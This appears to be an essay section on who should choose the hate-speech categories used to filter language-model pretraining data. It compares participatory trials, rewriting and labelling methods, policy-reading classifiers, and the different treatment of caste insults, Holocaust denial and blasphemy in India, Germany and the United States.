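Standards bodies can offer developers a finished list of categories. Ghosh and colleagues argue for AILuminate on the grounds that companies, customers and regulators need to mean the same thing by "hate", that no single company should define it, and that an association open to everyone can combine more expertise than any one member has. They want AILuminate to provide a common language for AI safety and the basis of an international standard.

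MLCommons developed the first taxonomy for its AI Safety Benchmark quickly and fairly informally. According to *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, a few of the paper's authors did most of the work over ten weeks. They took comments at weekly meetings and interviewed 12 civil society experts from outside the group. They also reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies, more than 50 sets of safety tests and at least ten sets of company content rules. Nearly all the outside organisations the paper thanks by name are British, and only one, the Antisemitism Policy Trust, exists to oppose hatred of a particular group.

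Each category of harm had to be widely recognised around the world as illegal, or pose an especially high risk to society or to individuals. The list had 13 categories, which became 12 in the version that Ghosh and colleagues describe. Hate presumably qualified because of its risks, since demeaning a group is legal in the United States and many other places. But the criteria don't specify how high a risk must be or what evidence would show it, so the people choosing the categories had to rely on their own judgement.

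For the later version, the working group chose the hazards and made other decisions by consensus. Anyone could join, but Ghosh and colleagues say most participants were researchers and engineers. Many of the paper's contributors worked for large technology companies, including Google, Meta, Intel and Nvidia, though others came from universities and a few from civil society.

Open membership doesn't make a group representative. A charity for people with albinism could have joined, but only if it had heard about the project and could spare someone to attend technical meetings. The taxonomy's similarity to 17 others is also presented as reassuring. But if the people who write these lists consult one another's work, they are likely to leave out the same groups, so agreement among the lists is weak evidence that they are complete.

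In its defence, MLCommons documented its process far better than most companies do, and it presents the standard as a minimum that developers are free to exceed. It also designed the standard to judge chatbots' answers, so people who use it for other purposes are partly responsible for the difficulty. Ghosh and colleagues let a chatbot describe a violent crime but not encourage one, which is sensible for a chatbot. But developers who applied the same rule to a corpus could remove a terrorist's manifesto that historians and moderators need a model to recognise. The guidance exempts educational material from the hate category, but a developer who copied only the category headings would miss that exemption.

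### The people under attack

Members of a group that faces abuse often recognise it when outsiders don't, as the Somali annotators did with the tweet about the Jareer. A poor filter can also harm them both by keeping abuse of them and by deleting their own writing. If knowledge and exposure to harm give people a claim to decide, theirs is stronger than that of an engineer who has neither. Tattle's work on Indian slurs puts this idea into practice. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument. It reports on a meeting of more than 45 specialists in San Francisco, who concluded that the communities AI harms most still have too few ways to take part.

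Deciding who speaks for a community is difficult. Members disagree about which words are insults, and some use slurs for themselves that others never want to hear. The loudest organisation may represent only a few of them. Communities can also claim injury to suppress criticism. Ambedkar's hosts sincerely believed that his text would offend Hindus, and if offended believers could have removed it from the record, Dalits would have lost one of their best arguments.

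These problems are reasons not to give any group a veto, but developers can still rely on what its members know. Dalit contributors can explain that an insult about cleaning sewers is an insult about caste, and they can identify harmless pages that a filter removed. If they disagree about a word, that is also useful to a developer, who could keep pages containing it. Decisions that set one group's interests against another's also need to involve people outside the group.

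So far, developers have mostly asked communities to fill in categories others had already chosen. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* presents Tattle's Hindi prompts as a way to make up for the main suppliers' lay understanding of Hindi-speaking India, but the prompts had to fit two existing categories. MLCommons also asked Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, to study which of those languages were ready for a future benchmark. Both projects could improve the tests, but neither gave participants power over the definition of hate, which still doesn't mention caste.

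### The general public

People who face no abuse also use these models and live with their effects. Supporters of public input argue that reasonable people will never agree on one definition of harm, but may accept a result they dislike if the procedure was fair. They say a fair procedure gives everyone an equal chance to contribute, so companies should ask the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that AI should follow principles that people widely consider fair, whether or not those principles are true.

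Huang's team, from Anthropic and a non-profit called the Collective Intelligence Project, recruited 1,002 American adults. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but the team could not balance it by race with the survey company's tools. The team also excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants suggested rules for a chatbot on Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates and any that were irrelevant, incomprehensible, or "hateful or offensive", which meant deciding what counted as hateful before the public could help define it.

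To choose among the rest, the team used voting patterns to divide participants into two groups with different opinions, then gave each statement a score:

*C* = *P*(agree | group A) × *P*(agree | group B)

Each *P* is the estimated chance that a random member of the group agrees. If 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other agree, the score is 0.72, just below the trial's effective cut-off of 0.723. If everyone in the larger group agrees but only half of the smaller group does, the score is 0.5. The team kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own list of principles.

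About half the ideas in the public's list matched Anthropic's. The public's list put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The team trained one model on each list and found almost no difference between them in general knowledge or mathematics. The model trained on the public's list showed less social bias in all nine areas tested. The result is encouraging for a first attempt, but one test of bias can't show whether the model follows the public's rules.

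*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, calls this process a kind of majority rule. That is only partly fair, because the formula lets either opinion group block a statement. But it protects people who vote differently on many subjects, not necessarily an ethnic or religious minority. Suppose that 2 percent of participants belong to a minority, are spread evenly between the two groups, and all reject a statement that everyone else supports. The statement would still score 0.98 × 0.98, or 0.96, which equals the highest score in the trial.

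For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to read English. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Harm filters commonly cover two of those three areas, so the high overall agreement is weak evidence that the public would accept a company's filter.

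OpenAI opens the announcement by saying that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. Yet its internal reviewers decided which proposals to adopt, and the company did not check the final wording with participants. It had practical reasons to keep the decision internal, since people who judge one answer at a time can't see risks such as mass political manipulation. The exercise was still a consultation, because the public couldn't overrule the company.

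Recruitment is also difficult. Some of the teams OpenAI funded in an earlier programme found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and most of the teams had serious trouble reaching people with poor internet access. The training data may still include other people's writing about them. For communities with little experience of AI, Huang and colleagues recommend more explanation of what the systems can and can't do, and more time for discussion.

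### The trial that changed the pretraining data

Neither company's trial dealt with pretraining data. Huang and colleagues gave both models the same pretraining data so that any difference would come from the two lists of principles, and OpenAI's participants judged a chatbot's answers. The main exception is ROOTS, the 1.6-terabyte corpus used to train the BLOOM model. Hugo Laurençon and colleagues describe the corpus, which covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, in *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2022). BigScience was a volunteer research project coordinated by the company Hugging Face.

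Participants suggested and documented sources, partly at hackathons organised with groups such as Masakhane and LatinX in AI. These sources supplied 62 percent of the text, and the other 38 percent came from OSCAR, a collection of web pages from Common Crawl. For those pages, a fluent speaker of each language helped choose the filter settings, including how many flagged words a page could contain. These speakers therefore had some control over a threshold, unlike participants in the other two trials.

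| Trial | Who took part | What they judged | Who had the last word | Changed pretraining data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 US adults | Rules for a chatbot | The research team | No |
| Collective alignment | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | A chatbot's answers | OpenAI | No |
| ROOTS | Volunteer researchers and language groups | Sources and filter settings | The project's members | Yes |

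ROOTS shows that people outside a large company can help choose pretraining data, but its volunteers spent most of their effort deciding what to include rather than what counts as harmful. People who join a research project are also no more typical of their language's speakers than engineers are of the public, and a fluent speaker may know nothing about the abuse faced by a minority who speak the same language. The hackathons were also limited to text that already existed. English made up about 30 percent of the corpus, while African languages such as Swahili and Yoruba together came to well under 0.1 percent. Nobody trained a second version of BLOOM on data chosen in the usual way, so the effect of the volunteers' choices on the model is unknown.

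### Many filters side by side

Perhaps no single definition of harm has to prevail. If one developer filters strictly, another lightly and a third according to the wishes of Tamil speakers, people can use whichever model suits them. Douek's preference for variety among platforms suggests this approach, and François and colleagues want AI safety to be decentralised and culturally plural. Variety would also limit the damage from mistakes, since a group missing from one taxonomy may appear in another.

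François and colleagues cite figures from Hugging Face, which hosts models for anyone to download, showing that its generative AI model repositories grew from 160,000 to 1.57 million in the two years to November 2024. Most of these models are modified versions of ones that somebody else pretrained, because only a handful of companies, mainly American and Chinese, can afford to train the largest models from scratch. A Tamil group that adapts one of those companies' models can change how it answers, but the group starts with a model trained on whatever the original filter left in. Longpre's experiments suggest that later training doesn't fully replace what a model missed in pretraining, at least for recognising abuse.

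Separate developers can also end up with similar filters. RefinedWeb, FLUX and a German phone model all used the Toulouse blocklist, and Jigsaw's comment dataset shaped the Allen Institute's and Nvidia's classifiers. Even a free choice among models would be of little use while most companies keep their taxonomies private, because users wouldn't know what each filter removes.

Coexistence is more realistic for smaller models. Projects such as Apertus and Olmo show that a public institution or a non-profit can train a capable model and publish its data, and a university could do the same for a single language. These models give people an alternative and researchers something to compare, but they don't change the filters in the products most people use.

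The legal scholars Molly Land and Emily Laidlaw have proposed that a social media platform's duties should grow with its dominance or its influence on democracy. If the same principle applied to pretraining, the researcher who trained a small Dutch model could use almost any word list. A company whose model serves hundreds of millions of people would have a much weaker claim to decide alone, and so would an organisation whose filtered corpus other developers start from.

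## How a taxonomy could be chosen, applied and revised

Whoever makes the decision needs a way to tell a good filter from a bad one. Applied to a filter, the ICCPR's three-part test covers whether the rule is public and predictable, which harm it should reduce, and whether a milder measure would do. Judging necessity and proportionality also means checking whether removing the data reduces the harm in the product people use, and whether that reduction is worth what the model and its users lose.

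Publishing a rule is not enough for legality, because small differences in wording change what it covers. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examines how moderation models treat slurs that members of a group use among themselves. Llama Guard's policy defines hate as demeaning or dehumanising people, so a faithful reading allows this use. The policy for ShieldGemma, a Google model, mentions racial slurs, so it is unclear whether the use is allowed. Another model, WildGuard, does not define its category for toxic language and hate speech.

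Necessity is the hardest part to satisfy, because a developer has to compare removing a page with the alternatives. The developer could instead give the page less weight in training, label it, rewrite it, add other text to offset it, or correct the model after training.

### Rewriting and tagging harmful pages

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues tested several of these measures on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They first had GPT-4o-mini score a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and give a short reason for each score. Mild profanity scores 1, a stereotype about a social group 3, a slur 4, and hate speech or a violent threat 5. Two cheaper models then scored the rest of the data on the same scale, and the researchers used the higher of the two scores to miss as little harmful content as possible.

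The paper prints its scoring prompt, so readers can see the prompt's weaknesses. The prompt doesn't define hate speech or list any protected groups. It gives 2 points to brief, indirect mentions of political or religious beliefs. In its worked example, a sentence saying that people should overthrow the government because it is corrupt scores 4 for "illegal activity". An American court would protect that sentence, while China's standard for training data would probably count it as inciting subversion.

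The choice of scoring model mattered too. Llama 3.1 8B gave an article about a student's robotic sunglasses 4 points, apparently because of a joke about the sun. A small Qwen model gave Christmas worksheets 3 points for "illegal activity". The researchers chose a larger Qwen model instead.

Next, they had a language model rewrite pages that scored from 1 to 3 as lessons for middle-school pupils, in formats such as a textbook chapter, a podcast or a conversation between parent and child. One original page is the caption of a postcard showing the 1920 lynching of three Black men in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a child asks about an old picture of people hanging from trees, and a parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of history connected to racism. The opening of this conversation omits the city, the year and the sale of such postcards to Americans as souvenirs.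 It also wrongly mentions trees, when the mob in Duluth used a lamp post. Later lines may restore some of the facts, but a developer who rewrites millions of pages this way would replace historical records with a small model's paraphrases.

For pages that scored 4 or 5, the researchers generated conversations in which a user makes a harmful request and an assistant politely refuses and explains why. They then turned these conversations into short articles on ethics.

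Finally, they inserted a special marker at random positions in unsafe text, with the markers amounting to 5 percent of the text's length, and never in safe text. The model learned to predict the marker near harmful material. When the model writes an answer, a program takes several possible continuations, checks how likely the marker is to follow each one, discards the half where it is most likely, and keeps the most probable of the rest.

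To test the result, Maini and colleagues gave each model ordinary safety training, then trained it further on school mathematics problems, which tends to weaken safety training. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
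| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With ethics articles added | 20.0% |
| With harmfulness markers added | about 8% |

Removing everything but the safest pages made the model slightly worse, but every milder measure improved it. Average scores on general ability tests stayed between 42.7 and 43.5 percent. Adding the markers only after pretraining was much less effective and left the figure at about 30 percent.

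This is good evidence against very strict filters, but it is inconclusive about moderate ones. Keeping only pages that score 0 excludes a page for one "damn", and the paper doesn't report the effect of removing only pages that score 5. The tests also cover requests for help with crimes such as hacking and fraud, so they are a poor measure of prejudice. Before the mathematics training, all the models refused almost every harmful request, so the benefit is clearest for models that other people will modify.

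Adding text is milder still, because it removes no pages. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that adding stories of well-behaved AI lowered average ability scores by at most 4 percentage points. Nobody has shown that adding text also works for hateful content.

### Giving a classifier the policy to read

To change the definition of harm an ordinary classifier uses, a developer has to label new examples and retrain it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two free models that instead take a written policy along with the text and return a label and their reasoning. A developer can add caste to the definition by adding a sentence to the policy, without retraining the model.

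The models are far from reliable. In its *Technical Report* (2025), OpenAI gave them several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. The larger model was correct 46.3 percent of the time and the smaller one 43.6 percent. OpenAI did not test how well they apply a policy in different languages, but the larger model scored 84.4 percent on general-knowledge questions in French and 60.2 percent in Yoruba, so the accuracy of its classification may well vary by language too.

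A harm taxonomy needs exceptions to spare news reports and scholarship, but exceptions are particularly hard to apply. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 invented chatbot conversations with policies of about 16 rules each. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model found the exact set of broken rules in 38.6 percent of cases. When the researchers added exceptions and conditions, the figure fell to 2.0 percent, but it rose to 42.3 percent when the model judged one rule at a time. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5 fell only from 54.0 to 35.3 percent. An exact match is a strict standard, and web pages are not conversations, but the result still supports von Cossel's method of splitting a law into separate questions. A common error, also seen with HarmFormer, was to treat a quoted or denied statement as one the speaker endorsed.

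A model may also keep applying its old definition after someone changes the policy. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) asked two small general-purpose models to judge 500 tweets, first without a policy and then with a hate speech policy that was looser or stricter than their first answers. The models changed their verdicts in 48 to 73 percent of the cases that the researchers counted as conflicts. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the two sets of conflicts add up to all 500 tweets and so seem to include some where the first answer was also right under the new policy. Even so, Neumann (2026) is right to warn in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that a written policy can't fully govern a model.

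Running such a model on every page would take too much computation. Beam's developers started with 245 billion raw web pages. A thousand machines, each processing one page per second, would need nearly eight years to get through them. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content its reasoning model examines, and a pretraining team would have to do something similar.

### Curating a corpus from a written specification

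An approach that takes less compute is to apply the written rules to a sample and train a small classifier on the results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes using this method to filter for quality. The developers wrote a prompt for each subject area, had a model score thousands of pages from 0 to 4, and trained classifiers to filter the rest. Mendu and colleagues built HarmFormer from a harm taxonomy in much the same way. Anyone challenging such a filter could change a sentence in the taxonomy, rescore the sample and see which pages' scores changed.

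Anthropic has used a specification to add training text instead of selecting it. Between pretraining and later training, its researchers trained a model on synthetic documents about the rules it should follow and the reasons for them, to help it apply those rules in situations that the later training examples don't cover. This could make a model better at explaining why caste insults are wrong, but it wouldn't restore a Dalit memoir that a filter had already removed.

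Young (2025), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, proposes that a model trained on filtered data filter the corpus again, that a new model train on the result, and that this repeat until a model approves of everything in its own training data. Young argues, correctly, that people could audit the resulting corpus more easily than the inside of a model. But a model's approval of its corpus doesn't make the corpus good. If the original taxonomy omitted caste, each new model could approve of caste abuse.

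These methods give a second party, such as a regulator, a university or a community group, different amounts of control.

| Method | What a second party could change | What would stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | The words | Its blindness to context |
| Trained classifier | The threshold | The definition behind its labels |
| Classifier that reads a policy | The policy | The model's own habits of judgement |
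| Curation from a specification | The specification, followed by a new classifier | Any model already trained |
| Labels kept with the text | Which labels lead to removal | Errors in the labels |

Of these options, only labels let several users of one corpus apply different definitions without rescoring every page. All the options require access to the filter or the data. Defaults also matter, because many users will never write a policy. *SingGuard* (2026) also accepts custom policies, and its built-in taxonomy includes "politically sensitive content".

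### A small core and labels for the rest

A layered design would remove a small core of material that nearly all legal systems condemn, and would keep and label material in contested categories. S-Eval, a taxonomy used in *ConsisGuard* (2026), offers some precedent for looking for common ground. It combines different countries' policies on language models and extracts the concerns they share.

Records of the sexual abuse of real children clearly belong in the core. Possessing them is a crime almost everywhere, and no one needs a chatbot trained on them. Pages that advertise such material belong there too. Some countries prohibit written fiction about such abuse and others allow it, so there is less agreement on whether it belongs in the core.

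Direct calls to kill or injure people are also a good candidate for the core, but few web pages still meet the US *Brandenburg* test of imminent lawless action by the time a crawler collects them. A core limited to what every country punishes would therefore include almost no hateful text. A developer who includes calls to violence has to do so because nearly every country punishes them in some circumstances, even if a particular page is legal in some countries. This is reasonable for a private company, since filtering a page doesn't punish anyone.

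This part of the core doesn't need a list of protected groups, because urging readers to kill Dalits, people with albinism or members of a political party is a call to violence in every case. The rule therefore covers groups that a list might leave out. It also needs an exception for pages that record or study such calls, or it would remove the transcripts of Rwanda's RTLM broadcasts.

Beyond violence, countries disagree about which speech to restrict and which groups to protect. Article 20 of the ICCPR is the closest they have to a common rule against inciting hatred, but it covers few traits and the United States does not fully accept it. Countries disagree even more about insults, historical denial, blasphemy, and material about sexuality. All of these would stay in the corpus, with labels recording the kind of speech on each page and whether the page uses it or only mentions it.

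Labels have drawbacks too. If a classifier wrongly marks many harmless pages about gay people, a model may learn to treat the whole subject as dangerous. A government could also demand that a company suppress everything with a certain label, which would be easier than asking it to find the material from scratch. Labeling abusive text also doesn't stop a model from learning from it.

### Checks before adoption

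Whoever chooses the taxonomy should run a proposed filter on a sample and count what it removes by group and dialect. Each group's sample has to be large enough to give a precise error rate. If a filter wrongly removes 10 percent of harmless pages about a group, a test on 100 such pages has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and a test on 1,000 has one of about 2. A developer could decide in advance how large a gap between groups it will accept, so that it isn't tempted to excuse a bad result.

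Maini and colleagues propose a "data safety report card" for every new dataset. It shows how many pages received each score and how often certain harmful phrases appear. The card is useful, but it doesn't show whose writing a filter removed. The phrases include "commit genocide" and "mob lynching", so a corpus with a lot of writing about history could look more dangerous than one without it.

People then need to read some of the pages. Reviewers from groups on the list are well placed to find harmless pages that the filter removed. Reviewers from unlisted groups should concentrate on the pages it kept, where they may recognise abuse that the taxonomy doesn't name. Disagreements between tools can help reviewers decide what to read. Stranisci and colleagues compared four pretraining filters with three models that check chatbot conversations, and found 2,948 sentences in the category of representation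 and toxicity that none of the four filters had flagged. However, the chatbot models' results correlated with Shutterstock's word list, so they can't be treated as an independent standard.

The developer should publish the threshold with the exact version of the classifier, since a score of 0.5 can mean something different after retraining. It should also date each version of the taxonomy and the prompt, and record the order of the rules, because *LPG* (2026) reports that existing models of this kind rely on the order in which a policy lists its rules. Publishing the taxonomy and prompt is practical, since OpenAI has already released a set of policies written as prompts that anyone can read and edit (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026).

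A complaints procedure first has to let people find out what the filter removed. A website's owner could enter the site's address and learn how many of its pages the filter had removed and under which category. A community group could report a kind of abuse that the taxonomy leaves out. Complaints would not change a model that the company had already trained, so the company would have to promise to answer them before it built the next corpus.

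### Caste insults, Holocaust denial and blasphemy in three countries

A developer that trains one model for users in India, Germany and the United States has to decide what to do with caste insults, Holocaust denial and blasphemy, which the three countries treat differently.

| | India | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caste insults | A crime if someone from outside the listed castes abuses a Dalit by caste name in public view | No offence specific to caste, but insulting an individual can be a crime | Generally lawful, apart from threats |
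| Holocaust denial | No specific offence | A crime if it could disturb the public peace | Lawful |
| Blasphemy | A crime if deliberate and malicious | A crime if it could disturb the public peace | Lawful |

Under a strictest-law rule, the developer removes whatever any of the three countries prohibits, which means removing all three kinds of speech. The rule is easy to explain to governments, and it gives the most protection if the developer releases an uncorrected model. But it gives American users a model shaped by Indian and German criminal law, and Indian users one shaped by a German law that their parliament never passed.

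It would also remove many harmless pages. Suppose a corpus of 1 billion pages contains 100,000 pages of each of three prohibited kinds, and the developer uses one classifier for each kind. If each classifier catches 80 percent of its targets and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of everything else, together they would remove 240,000 prohibited pages and up to 15 million others, so about 98 percent of the removals would be mistakes. Many of the wrongly removed pages would probably be about caste, Jewish history or religion. They could include a Dalit memoir that repeats an insult, Ambedkar's *Annihilation of Caste*, and the 2000 British judgment against David Irving, which quotes his denials at length to show that they are false.

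A shared-core rule removes only what all three countries condemn. None of these three kinds of speech qualifies, so every page stays unless it also calls for violence. This rule is the cheapest to apply, and it keeps the memoir, Ambedkar's book and the judgment. The people it harms are mainly Dalits and Jews. The model would learn from unlabelled abuse of them, and the developer, with no record of where the abuse was, would have to rely entirely on later training to stop the model from repeating it.

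A labelling rule keeps the same pages but marks the insults and the denial. The memoir's label would record that the author quotes a caste insult, and the judgment's label would record that the court refutes the denial. The developer could use the labels to give the worst pages less weight in training, as OpenAI reweighted images for DALL·E 2, or to train the model to recognise and reject such content. The developer could then apply German law to the product it offers in Germany without removing anything from the model used in India.

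Blasphemy should probably have no label of its own. Protecting a belief from insult is a weak aim under the human rights test, and a label would mainly help governments that want to silence critics of religion. The developer could label hatred of believers instead, but would need to test carefully that the classifier doesn't confuse it with insults to the religion. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 made this mistake when it classed a vulgar insult to a central figure of Christianity as an attack based on religious affiliation.

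The labelling rule is the most expensive of the three. The standard English tools barely cover caste insults, so someone has to build a classifier for them, with help from Dalit contributors. The 15 million mistaken removals become up to 15 million mistaken labels, which still do some damage, but less. A developer that publishes its corpus might also be distributing Holocaust denial in Germany, and would need legal advice on whether the research exemption applies. If it releases the model for download, users can ignore the German settings.

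Labelling still seems the best choice for a company that offers only a corrected chatbot, because it keeps the evidence about caste and the Holocaust and gives the company a way to limit the abuse. A developer releasing an uncorrected model could label pages and also delete those that score very high for insults or denial, while keeping pages that quote or refute them.

Labelling is also easier to revise. When Germany extended its law on Holocaust denial to other genocides in 2022, a developer following the strictest-law rule would have had to start removing pages about disputed massacres for users everywhere. A developer using labels could have added a label to the next version of the corpus and changed only the German product in the meantime.
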